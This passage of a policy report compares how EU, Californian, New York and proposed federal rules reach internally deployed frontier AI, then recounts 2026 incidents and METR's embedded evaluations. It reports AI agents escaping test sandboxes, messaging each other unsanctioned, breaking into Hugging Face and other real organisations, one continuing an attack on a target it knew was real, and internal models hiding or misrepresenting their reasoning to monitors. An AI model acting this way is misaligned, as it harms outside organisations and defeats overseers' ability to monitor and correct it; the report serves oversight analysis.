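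The lack of a definition for "extensively" has a somewhat limited effect, because the word appears in the duty to review assessments but not in the duty to send quarterly summaries. A developer that considered its internal use light would still have to summarise its assessments of the risk. But it might have put off the most thorough assessment, in which case the summary would contain little.

The federal bill would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, which is far more than either state can demand. But its main sanction is a ban on deployment by developers that don't comply, and it defines "deploy" as releasing a system outside the developer's custody. The ban would therefore not affect a company that never released its system. The bill directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, both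 of which could occur inside a company long before any release.

| Law | What brings internal use under it | What the regulator receives without asking | How the regulator learns whom to supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Disputed; most likely, putting a system into service in the EU | The company's safety framework, a general description of its procedures | Developers notify it of models above the computing threshold |
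| California's SB 53 | Internal use by a large frontier developer | Confidential quarterly summaries | No register |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, if the model is at least partly developed, deployed or operating in New York | Confidential quarterly summaries | A register of developers, renewed every two years |
| Proposed federal act | Development for use in interstate or foreign commerce | Nothing specific to internal use | No register |

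### A model that changes between assessments

Most of these rules are written as if a model stays much the same between assessments. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses an internal model in January. Throughout February, its engineers train the model further every day, connect it to new tools and give it new tasks. By March the model may be far more capable. Both state laws let companies choose their own criteria for when a change requires a new disclosure. If each day's change looks too small to meet those criteria, the company discloses nothing until the next quarterly summary, which doesn't have to include the test results.

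What a company discloses can depend heavily on which earlier version of a model it uses for comparison. Suppose the model passes 40% of a set of hacking tests in January and gains one percentage point on each of February's 20 working days. The company has promised to disclose any change of five points or more, which could mean a change since the previous day or since the January assessment. If it compares each version with the previous day's, no change exceeds one point, and the model reaches 60% without a disclosure. If it compares each version with the one it assessed in January, it has to make a disclosure on the fifth working day.

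Public models change too, but developers tend to release them in numbered versions because customers want a product to behave predictably. An internal model has no such customers. Engineers can also split it into variants, such as one for writing code and another for running experiments, and each may then develop differently. An assessment of the original would gradually become less informative about all of them.

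The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals with this better. It lists events that can require an updated report, including access to additional tools and an increase in the computing power a model uses while it runs. The new tools in February would count. But the developer still decides whether a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case that the model is safe, and it could treat each new tool as minor. And the code would help only if the act covered the internal model.

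The federal bill would rely on an assessment before release and on annual updates to Congress about the evaluation programme. The model in the January example might never be released, so it might never be assessed. The company could also replace it before the next annual update.

### What regulators cannot find out

A regulator can learn about a public model from researchers who test it, customers who complain and competitors who look for faults. It gets no such evidence about an internal model, so it depends on the developer or on leaks.

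Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. To show that the law applies to a model, a regulator needs facts such as the model's training computation and what it does. But it may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. The federal bill would let officials request the model itself, but they would first have to know that it existed.

This probably hinders the search for models more than the search for companies. Few firms can afford to train a frontier model, and most of them are well known. Stix and colleagues expect Safe Superintelligence to keep its systems in-house until it has built a superintelligence, but even that company has announced its plans publicly. An official could easily write to it but would not know which models to ask about. New York's register has the same limitation, since it lists developers but not their internal systems.

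The quarterly summaries should reveal more, but neither state has an independent way to check them. A developer can leave out the underlying test data and the methods behind its conclusions. Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets, and a confidential report is a sensible compromise, but confidentiality doesn't have to prevent verification. American inspectors work at nuclear plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

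In the EU, the equivalent problem is that the most detailed document comes too late. Under the code of practice, a developer writes a full report on a model's capabilities and test results when it places the model on the market. Before that, regulators mainly see the company's safety framework. They might know that a developer had promised to test internal models, but not what the tests found.

Incident reports are a partial remedy. New York requires a report on a critical safety incident within 72 hours and California within 15 days, and both shorten this to 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report must state whether the incident involved internal use. But reporting depends on the company noticing the incident and recognising how serious it is. If a scheming model hid what it had done, the company might not know there was anything to report.

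California also protects some whistleblowers. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can raise concerns anonymously through an internal channel, and the company must give them monthly updates on its investigation. New York's act has no equivalent. California's protections could be valuable because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a summary is wrong. But they cover only staff with safety responsibilities, and an ordinary engineer might be the first to see a model misbehave.

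### What a review of the regulator could find

Foreign experts could find many of these weaknesses by reading the laws. They would see that nobody has defined "extensively", that California has no register and that neither state can verify a summary. They could recommend a definition or a new inspection power, as the nuclear reviewers recommended more inspectors for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. In Brussels, they could ask whether the AI Office regards a model that writes its successor's code as "purely internal", and whether it has put its answer in writing.

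In interviews, reviewers could ask how many quarterly summaries the regulator had received, who had read them and whether anyone had sent a company further questions. A regulator that had received 20 summaries and queried none of them might lack staff, confidence or technical knowledge. Reviewers could also compare companies' published criteria for disclosing changes, and might find that one company measured change from the last assessment and another from the previous day.

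The American framework for testing models before release is federal, but the adopted rules on internal use in this comparison are state laws. A peer review that covered only federal agencies would therefore miss California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's Department of Financial Services.

Foreign reviewers might be unable to read the summaries. California lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the list does not include them. Reviewers could still examine the regulator's procedures for handling a summary, or perhaps see one with the sensitive parts removed.

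Suppose Arland, the invented country whose regulator had no power to ask about internal models, adopted California's law. The engineers' model would appear in a quarterly summary, and the visiting experts could confirm that the summary had arrived on time. The summary might describe the model as a coding assistant that cannot start training runs. If an engineer had given it that permission the week before, the regulator's files would not show the change. Somebody would have to check the settings on the developer's computers, and the law would not give the regulator or the visiting experts the power to do so.

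## What the 2026 agent breaches and evaluators inside companies revealed

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during the companies' own tests. Some were internal models that no customer had used. The disclosures gave outsiders a rare look at what happens inside a developer, and a few independent evaluators have since seen more.

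### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that it had contained a break-in to its systems by an AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had been taking a test of hacking ability in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

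OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which followed on 26 August, traces the trouble back to May:

- **12 May:** an agent in a training run leaves a message for other agents, which OpenAI had not intended them to be able to do.
- **Late May:** an OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **4–8 July:** heavy activity by the agents causes an outage. The security team rebuilds the affected service, which happens to erase the messages, and testing resumes.
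- **11–12 July:** agents break into Hugging Face.
- **19 July:** an OpenAI security alert flags suspicious activity.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face.

The managers who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were, although colleagues had seen them more than a month earlier. In its first statement, OpenAI gave a more flattering account, saying that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier.

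The first statement also described the most capable model involved as "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the models had used four accounts on other online services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. Another internal model gained administrator access in a separate test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

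OpenAI had automated monitors that might have stopped the break-in, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It used them to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents inside the company. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, since the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

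The software around the model also made a large difference. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A regulator that tested only the public product could therefore have correctly concluded that it was fairly safe while learning almost nothing about how a similar model behaved inside the company.

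### The three organisations Anthropic's models entered

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, describes them.

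In each case, Claude had gained access to the systems of a real organisation while trying to break into a fictional one. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data.

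The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised that the target was real and continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That view is reasonable for a model that believed it was in an exercise, but less so for Opus 4.7. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model chose to stop, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

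The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. Once somebody looked, finding it took two days. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. If Anthropic had stayed silent, the public would probably never have heard about them. Hugging Face, by contrast, had caught the intruder itself and needed OpenAI only to find out whose it was.

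Other developers may have had similar incidents, and Anthropic encouraged them to search their own records. In a first scan, METR (2026), the non-profit that evaluates AI models, found no sign that agents had hacked outsiders during its tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The disclosures also don't show that other companies had no incidents, because a company that has disclosed nothing may not have looked.

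### What the rules on paper would have shown

A foreign team reading company policies before July would have learned that OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning and that both companies kept their hacking tests away from the internet. This was broadly accurate as policy. The problems were an exception in the monitoring and a faulty setting, neither of which was likely to appear in a document written for a regulator.

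An inspector inside OpenAI could have asked which tests the monitors did not cover and read a sample of the agents' messages. But access alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's staff had far more access than any inspector would get, and some saw the warning signs, but the concern did not reach the right people. Similarly, Anthropic and Irregular could both have read the test records at any time.

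The incidents also complicate the case for more testing. AI laws encourage developers to find out whether a model can hack, and developers usually measure its full ability by removing some of the safeguards in the version customers use. A regulator that demanded such tests without checking where companies ran them could make break-ins more likely. Peer reviewers could check whether the regulator has rules for containing models during tests.

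### The European inquiry

The European Commission's AI Office first relied on documents that the two companies supplied voluntarily. It judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin, who cited a Euronews report. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she did not name the companies. The requests covered, among other subjects, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

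*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

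Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers these breaches. Both sets happened during testing, and the act exempts research and testing that a developer does before it puts a model on the market. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has no authority over some of the most serious AI incidents yet disclosed.

People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure of the risk assessment the act requires for the most powerful models. On this view, the Commission would use the escape as evidence that the company had misjudged what its models could do, rather than regulate the test itself.

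This reply is more convincing for some of the models than for others. OpenAI's prototype never went on sale, so the company can argue that it had no duties under the act for that model. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are commercial models, and if any of them was already on sale in Europe when its developer ran the test, the exemption for testing before sale would not apply. This could matter in OpenAI's case because Sol agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset, although the prototype did most of the damage.

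The lawyers' opponents might also point out that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". But that phrase seems to mean deliberate trials, and neither company meant its models to reach real targets. The companies may have another defence, since the breaches happened before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August.

This inquiry would be an excellent case for a peer review of the AI Office. Reviewers could ask why the formal requests came only in the autumn, although both companies had made the matter public in July, and whether the office had engineers who could judge the answers. They could also ask what legal advice it received about the exemption.

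### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR has seen more of a developer's internal work than most outsiders have. Its 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much their conclusions can depend on access.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The company had shared its February risk report and some unpublished material. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence did not support it, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". A capable regulator could find errors like these by reading carefully, without visiting the company.

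The next assessment needed much more access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

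METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

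The main published evidence is an index that combines many test scores. On this index, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable calculations gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Possible reasons for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, and that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

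Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. An outsider who followed every product launch could therefore have missed the acceleration.

#### What the August risk report left out

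Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This measure differs slightly from METR's because it compares research with and without AI, while METR's compares current progress with past progress.

METR also read the private version of the same report, which was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

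Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research, which is meant as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

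A regulator with only the public report would have had little reason to question the company in August. The public wording was not false, and the private estimate was also slightly below two. But the public version left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was, the two things a supervisor would most want to know. California's quarterly summaries could have the same weakness.

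#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is credible, because a detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research would be valuable to its competitors and might encourage the race that worries many safety researchers.

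METR could still state its overall conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent deletion because readers know that something is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

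### The terms of access

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with ongoing access to a company's staff, systems or records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic supplies their equipment and office space.

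In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced its own agreements with four organisations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risk at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal version of the August risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
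| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as the company's own risk team does | No veto, but can require some redactions |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

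The terms at Anthropic improved quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to the work before the October announcement, and the company could still have blocked publication. They saw only the report itself.

The two companies' terms differ in ways that could matter after another incident. A team with broad access might find a problem, such as messages between agents, that nobody had asked it to investigate and that an assessor with a narrow scope might never see. Delaying publication can be sensible while a company fixes a security flaw, but it could also hide bad news until after a product launch.

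All of this access depends on the companies' consent. Anthropic links its decision partly to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge does not entitle METR to stay if a company changes its mind, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful. METR's published criticism suggests it has resisted this pressure so far, but the public cannot know what it might have written if it had a legal right of entry.

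There are also few evaluators. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It also gives technical help to the European AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Foreign reviewers who wanted a second opinion on a regulator's evidence might find that METR had helped to produce both the evidence and the regulator's view of it.

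Wider coverage is possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR said that, with a few exceptions it noted, redactions had not removed information important to its conclusions. But the four companies may not be typical, because a developer with poor controls has more reason to refuse to take part.

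Each evaluator with deep access also becomes a target for spies and thieves. METR disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Companies can fairly ask about an evaluator's security before giving it access, and a government would ask harder questions of a foreign inspector.

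Even a well-protected evaluator has no agreed standard to apply. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores may show only that training has taught the model to pass the tests. METR mostly has to form a judgement and explain it. Redactions therefore do more harm, because other experts need the evidence to decide whether the judgement was sound.

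Neither company's published terms mention access to military networks. Anthropic would have little to offer METR there, because it cannot see how the Pentagon has used Claude Gov.

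## How much frontier-AI risk would fall outside a review

Some of the agents that broke out of tests in 2026 were models the public had never used, and even Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. Both facts suggest that a peer review of civilian regulators would miss much of the risk from frontier AI, but neither is enough to estimate the share.

It is unclear whether anyone has published an estimate. Trager and colleagues argue that civilian regulation should come first, but they support this with model counts and investment figures rather than an estimate of risk. Anyone who wants a number has to build one from assumptions. The result will be rough, but building it shows which assumptions matter and where people disagree.

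### A formula for the share

The first step is to divide frontier AI into activities, such as public deployment and internal deployment, and to give each activity three numbers:

- *r* is the amount of risk it creates, for instance the expected harm over the next year. Only the proportions matter, so it is convenient to make the total 100 points.
- *s* is the fraction of that risk within the regulator's legal powers, from 0 to 1.
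- *q* is the chance that the regulator learns enough about the covered part to act.

The *coverage share* is the fraction of total estimated risk that arises from activities within the reviewed regulator's legal powers. With Σ standing for a sum over all the activities, the formula is:

coverage share = Σrs / Σr

Legal powers are of little use to a regulator that doesn't know what is going on. The *effective share* therefore includes q as well:

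effective share = Σrsq / Σr

The table applies both formulas to Arland, assuming it has adopted California's rules on internal use. All the numbers are invented.

| Activity | r | s | q | rs | rsq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public deployment | 40 | 1 | 0.7 | 40 | 28 |
| Internal deployment | 40 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |
| Commercial models in classified use | 15 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| State-built models | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
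| Total | 100 | | | 63 | 34.6 |

Arland's regulator has full powers over models on public sale, and it hears about many of their faults from customers, researchers and rival companies. For internal models, it receives a quarterly summary that it cannot check. When the defence ministry runs a commercial model on a classified network, the regulator can still ask the supplier about the version sold to other customers, so s is 0.2 rather than zero. The law does not cover the ministry's own models at all.

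The coverage share is 63% and the effective share is 34.6%, so 37 points of risk lie outside the regulator's powers, and the regulator would on average miss another 28.4 points that lie inside them. Visiting experts could help with the 28.4 points, for example by recommending that the regulator hire more engineers. Only Arland's parliament could do much about the other 37, although the experts could report the gap.

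The effective share does not measure the share of harm that the regulator would prevent, because the regulator might learn about a dangerous model and then act too late or lose in court.

### Which numbers matter most

Changing one or two inputs at a time shows how far the answer depends on each.

| Change to the invented example | Coverage share | Effective share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 34.6% |
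| 20 points of risk move from public to internal deployment | 53% | 23.6% |
| The regulator gets full powers over internal deployment (s = 1) | 83% | 40.6% |
| It learns as much about covered internal use as about public use (q = 0.7) | 63% | 42.6% |
| Both of the last two changes | 83% | 56.6% |
| Both kinds of military use are twice as risky | 55% | 29.3% |
| State-built models get the same s and q as commercial models in classified use | 64% | 34.8% |

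Internal deployment has the most influence here because it accounts for a large share of the risk, and regulators have weak powers over it and poor information about it. Full powers alone add 6 points to the effective share and better information alone adds 8, but together they add 22. If a parliament extended its law to internal models without giving the regulator a way to check what companies reported, the coverage share would rise greatly but safety would improve little.

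State-built models hardly affect the result, but only because the example gives them 5 points. Someone who thinks a secret military project is the main danger might give them 40 and leave the other rows unchanged. The coverage share would then be 47% and the effective share 26%. Two people could agree on every legal question and still reach very different estimates because they disagree about r, so anyone publishing an estimate should give a range and say whose judgement each end reflects.

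The values of s and q are averages that should be weighted by risk, rather than by the number of models or incidents. If Arland's regulator had powers over nine of a company's ten internal models, but the tenth was the only one that could start training runs, that model might carry most of the risk, and s could be below 0.5 rather than 0.9. Likewise, q would be low if a regulator heard about nine incidents out of ten but the one it missed was the only serious one.

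*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives some reason to expect that pattern. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. A regulator can hardly learn from a company what the company's own monitors have missed, so q may be lowest for the models with the highest r.

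### Counting each risk once

One model can appear in several rows, because it might serve the public, write code for its developer and summarise intelligence for an army. Entering the model's total risk in each row would count it three times, so the rows should list activities and the harm each could cause. A cyber-attack that a customer plans with the model belongs in the first row, and harm caused by an officer relying on its mistaken advice belongs in the third. If thieves copy the model, the theft belongs in the row that covers the computers they took it from.

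Harm that starts in one activity and ends in another is harder to classify. An internal model might insert a flaw into its successor that injures people after the successor is released. The estimate could count this harm under internal deployment, where the problem began, or under public deployment, where people got hurt. If 10 of the 40 internal points in the example are of this kind, moving them to public deployment raises the coverage share from 63% to 68% and the effective share from 34.6% to 40.1%. Counting them in both rows gives 66% and 38%.

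Such harm is probably best counted at the stage where somebody last had a good chance to stop it. A flaw that release tests could reveal would count under public deployment, while one that only the training records could reveal would count under internal deployment, because the regulator's powers over the finished product would not help. Whoever makes the estimate has to state the rule they used, since the choice alone can move the answer by several points.

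### Who owns the chips

Data on who owns computing power can narrow some of these guesses. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Governments appear to own much less. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, made about 15% of its AI sales in 2025 to "sovereign AI" projects, its term for projects that governments outside the United States support. Companies seem to own most of the chips even in these projects, according to Epoch AI's guide to its data. The "China" category in the data also means companies based in China, not the Chinese state.

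This suggests that few states could train a frontier model on their own machines, which supports a small r for state-built models. The ownership figures are much less informative about classified use of commercial models, because Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. An intelligence agency's work on Amazon's computers would appear under Amazon. The figures also cover far more than frontier AI. Epoch AI says most AI computing power probably goes to other things, such as choosing which advertisements people see.

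### Research computing and customer computing

The split of each developer's computing power between research and customers is a more useful figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and running models for customers. The R&D share was higher in 2024.

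Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more on computing for R&D in 2025 (about $4.1 billion) than on running models for customers ($2.7 billion). It inferred the second figure from press reports of $4.5 billion in revenue and a 40% gross margin, treating the remaining 60% of revenue as the cost of running the models.

The invented example gives public and internal deployment 40 points each, which happens to match OpenAI's even split. Anthropic's figures imply a ratio of about 60 to 40 in favour of R&D. Splitting the 80 points in that ratio gives internal deployment 48 and public deployment 32, which lowers the coverage share to 59% and the effective share to 30.2%.

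However, research computing is only a rough measure of internal deployment. Much of it goes to experiments in which a model does no useful work, and a failed training run can use as much electricity as a successful one. A few agents with permission to change the company's security settings could also create a lot of risk with very little computing power.

A count of the work that agents do inside a company would be more useful for the estimate. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) gives company figures showing that, by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which is substantial internal deployment on any definition. If every developer reported this ratio each quarter, a regulator could follow the trend, though it would also need to know what the agents had permission to do.

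### Government spending

States appear to spend far less on AI than companies do. Trager and colleagues cite estimates that the United States government invested about $3 billion in AI in 2022, while American firms invested about $47 billion, which makes the government's share about 6%. But these figures predate GenAI.mil and the move to commercial models on classified networks. The $3 billion also covers the whole federal government, not just defence.

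Company spending has since grown enormously. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic alone plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute. That figure isn't directly comparable to the government's $3 billion, since one is a company's future plans and the other is a single year's investment, but it shows how expensive it would be for a state to compete.

Spending is a flawed proxy for an army's AI capabilities because an army can buy access to a model instead of developing its own. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic gave it a version of one of the best models in the world for up to $200 million, about a twentieth of what Anthropic spent on R&D computing that year. Judged by spending, the Pentagon's AI capabilities would have looked about 20 times smaller than Anthropic's, though in some respects they were nearly the same. Secret budgets make the comparison even less reliable.

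### The delay between internal use and release

If a company uses a model for months before selling it, more of the risk comes from internal deployment. Claude Mythos Preview is an unusually well-documented case. Anthropic saw signs early in training that the model would be very capable, and for the first time held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic made an early version available internally on 24 February 2026.

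Anthropic published the system card (its report on the model's abilities and risks) 42 days later, on 7 April, according to an online summary titled *Claude Mythos Preview*. Even then, only a small number of partners received the model, for defensive cybersecurity work. The general public waited until 9 June for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a model of the same class. The delay was thus six or 15 weeks, depending on what counts as a release.

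IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic considered the final one greatly improved. Customers benefited from the delay before release, but the company's own systems were exposed to the worst version of the model.

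Even a short delay before release can matter if developers produce new models quickly. A company that finished a new model every three months and released each one after six weeks would have its best model available only internally for almost half the year. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that early access to the model Astra let the company move some plans forward by six months. Liberty quotes Sottiaux as calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release.

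An average delay would still understate the problem, because it can include only models that companies eventually release. It would leave out the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which OpenAI never intended to sell. The average may also rise soon. Mills reports a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

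Patel (2026), in *Anthropic &amp; OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the delay to grow for commercial reasons too. Before a release, a company has to build filters, interfaces and secure connections to cloud providers, and train the model to do things that only customers want, such as designing slides. None of this helps a company that mainly wants to use the model to build the next one. The argument is plausible, but customers pay for much of the research, and a developer that stopped releasing its best models could lose those customers to a rival.

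### What a few months' lead is worth

The delay can be turned into a rough difference in ability. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If internal models follow the same trend as public ones, the gap is:

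ratio of task lengths = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

For a two-month lead, this is 2^(2 ÷ 3.6), or about 1.5. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a longer doubling time of about 131 days for the period since 2023, and the table shows the effect of using that estimate instead.

| Lead of the internal model | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (Mythos Preview to partners) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
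| Two months | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 15 weeks (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| Six months (GPT-4) | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |

The last row applies the 2026 trend to a delay like GPT-4's, and does not measure GPT-4's own lead in 2022 and 2023. It illustrates Patel's point that as progress speeds up, a delay of the same length hides a larger difference in ability.

The ratios are more reliable than the time horizons behind them because they depend only on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more allowance for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. A systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR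 recruited more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Equal ratios between time horizons don't always represent equal progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters less for today's models, which can manage tasks of many hours, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

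Results on test tasks may also exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If so, a model with a two-month lead can in practice complete tasks less than 1.5 times as long.

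None of this measures risk directly. A model that can work for twice as long might be no more dangerous if it has only become better at fixing software bugs and has no access to anything important. But a small improvement might let a model finish a cyber-attack that its predecessor always abandoned at the last step. The harm also depends on safeguards, permissions and who is giving the instructions, none of which a time horizon measures.

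### A comparison with nuclear material

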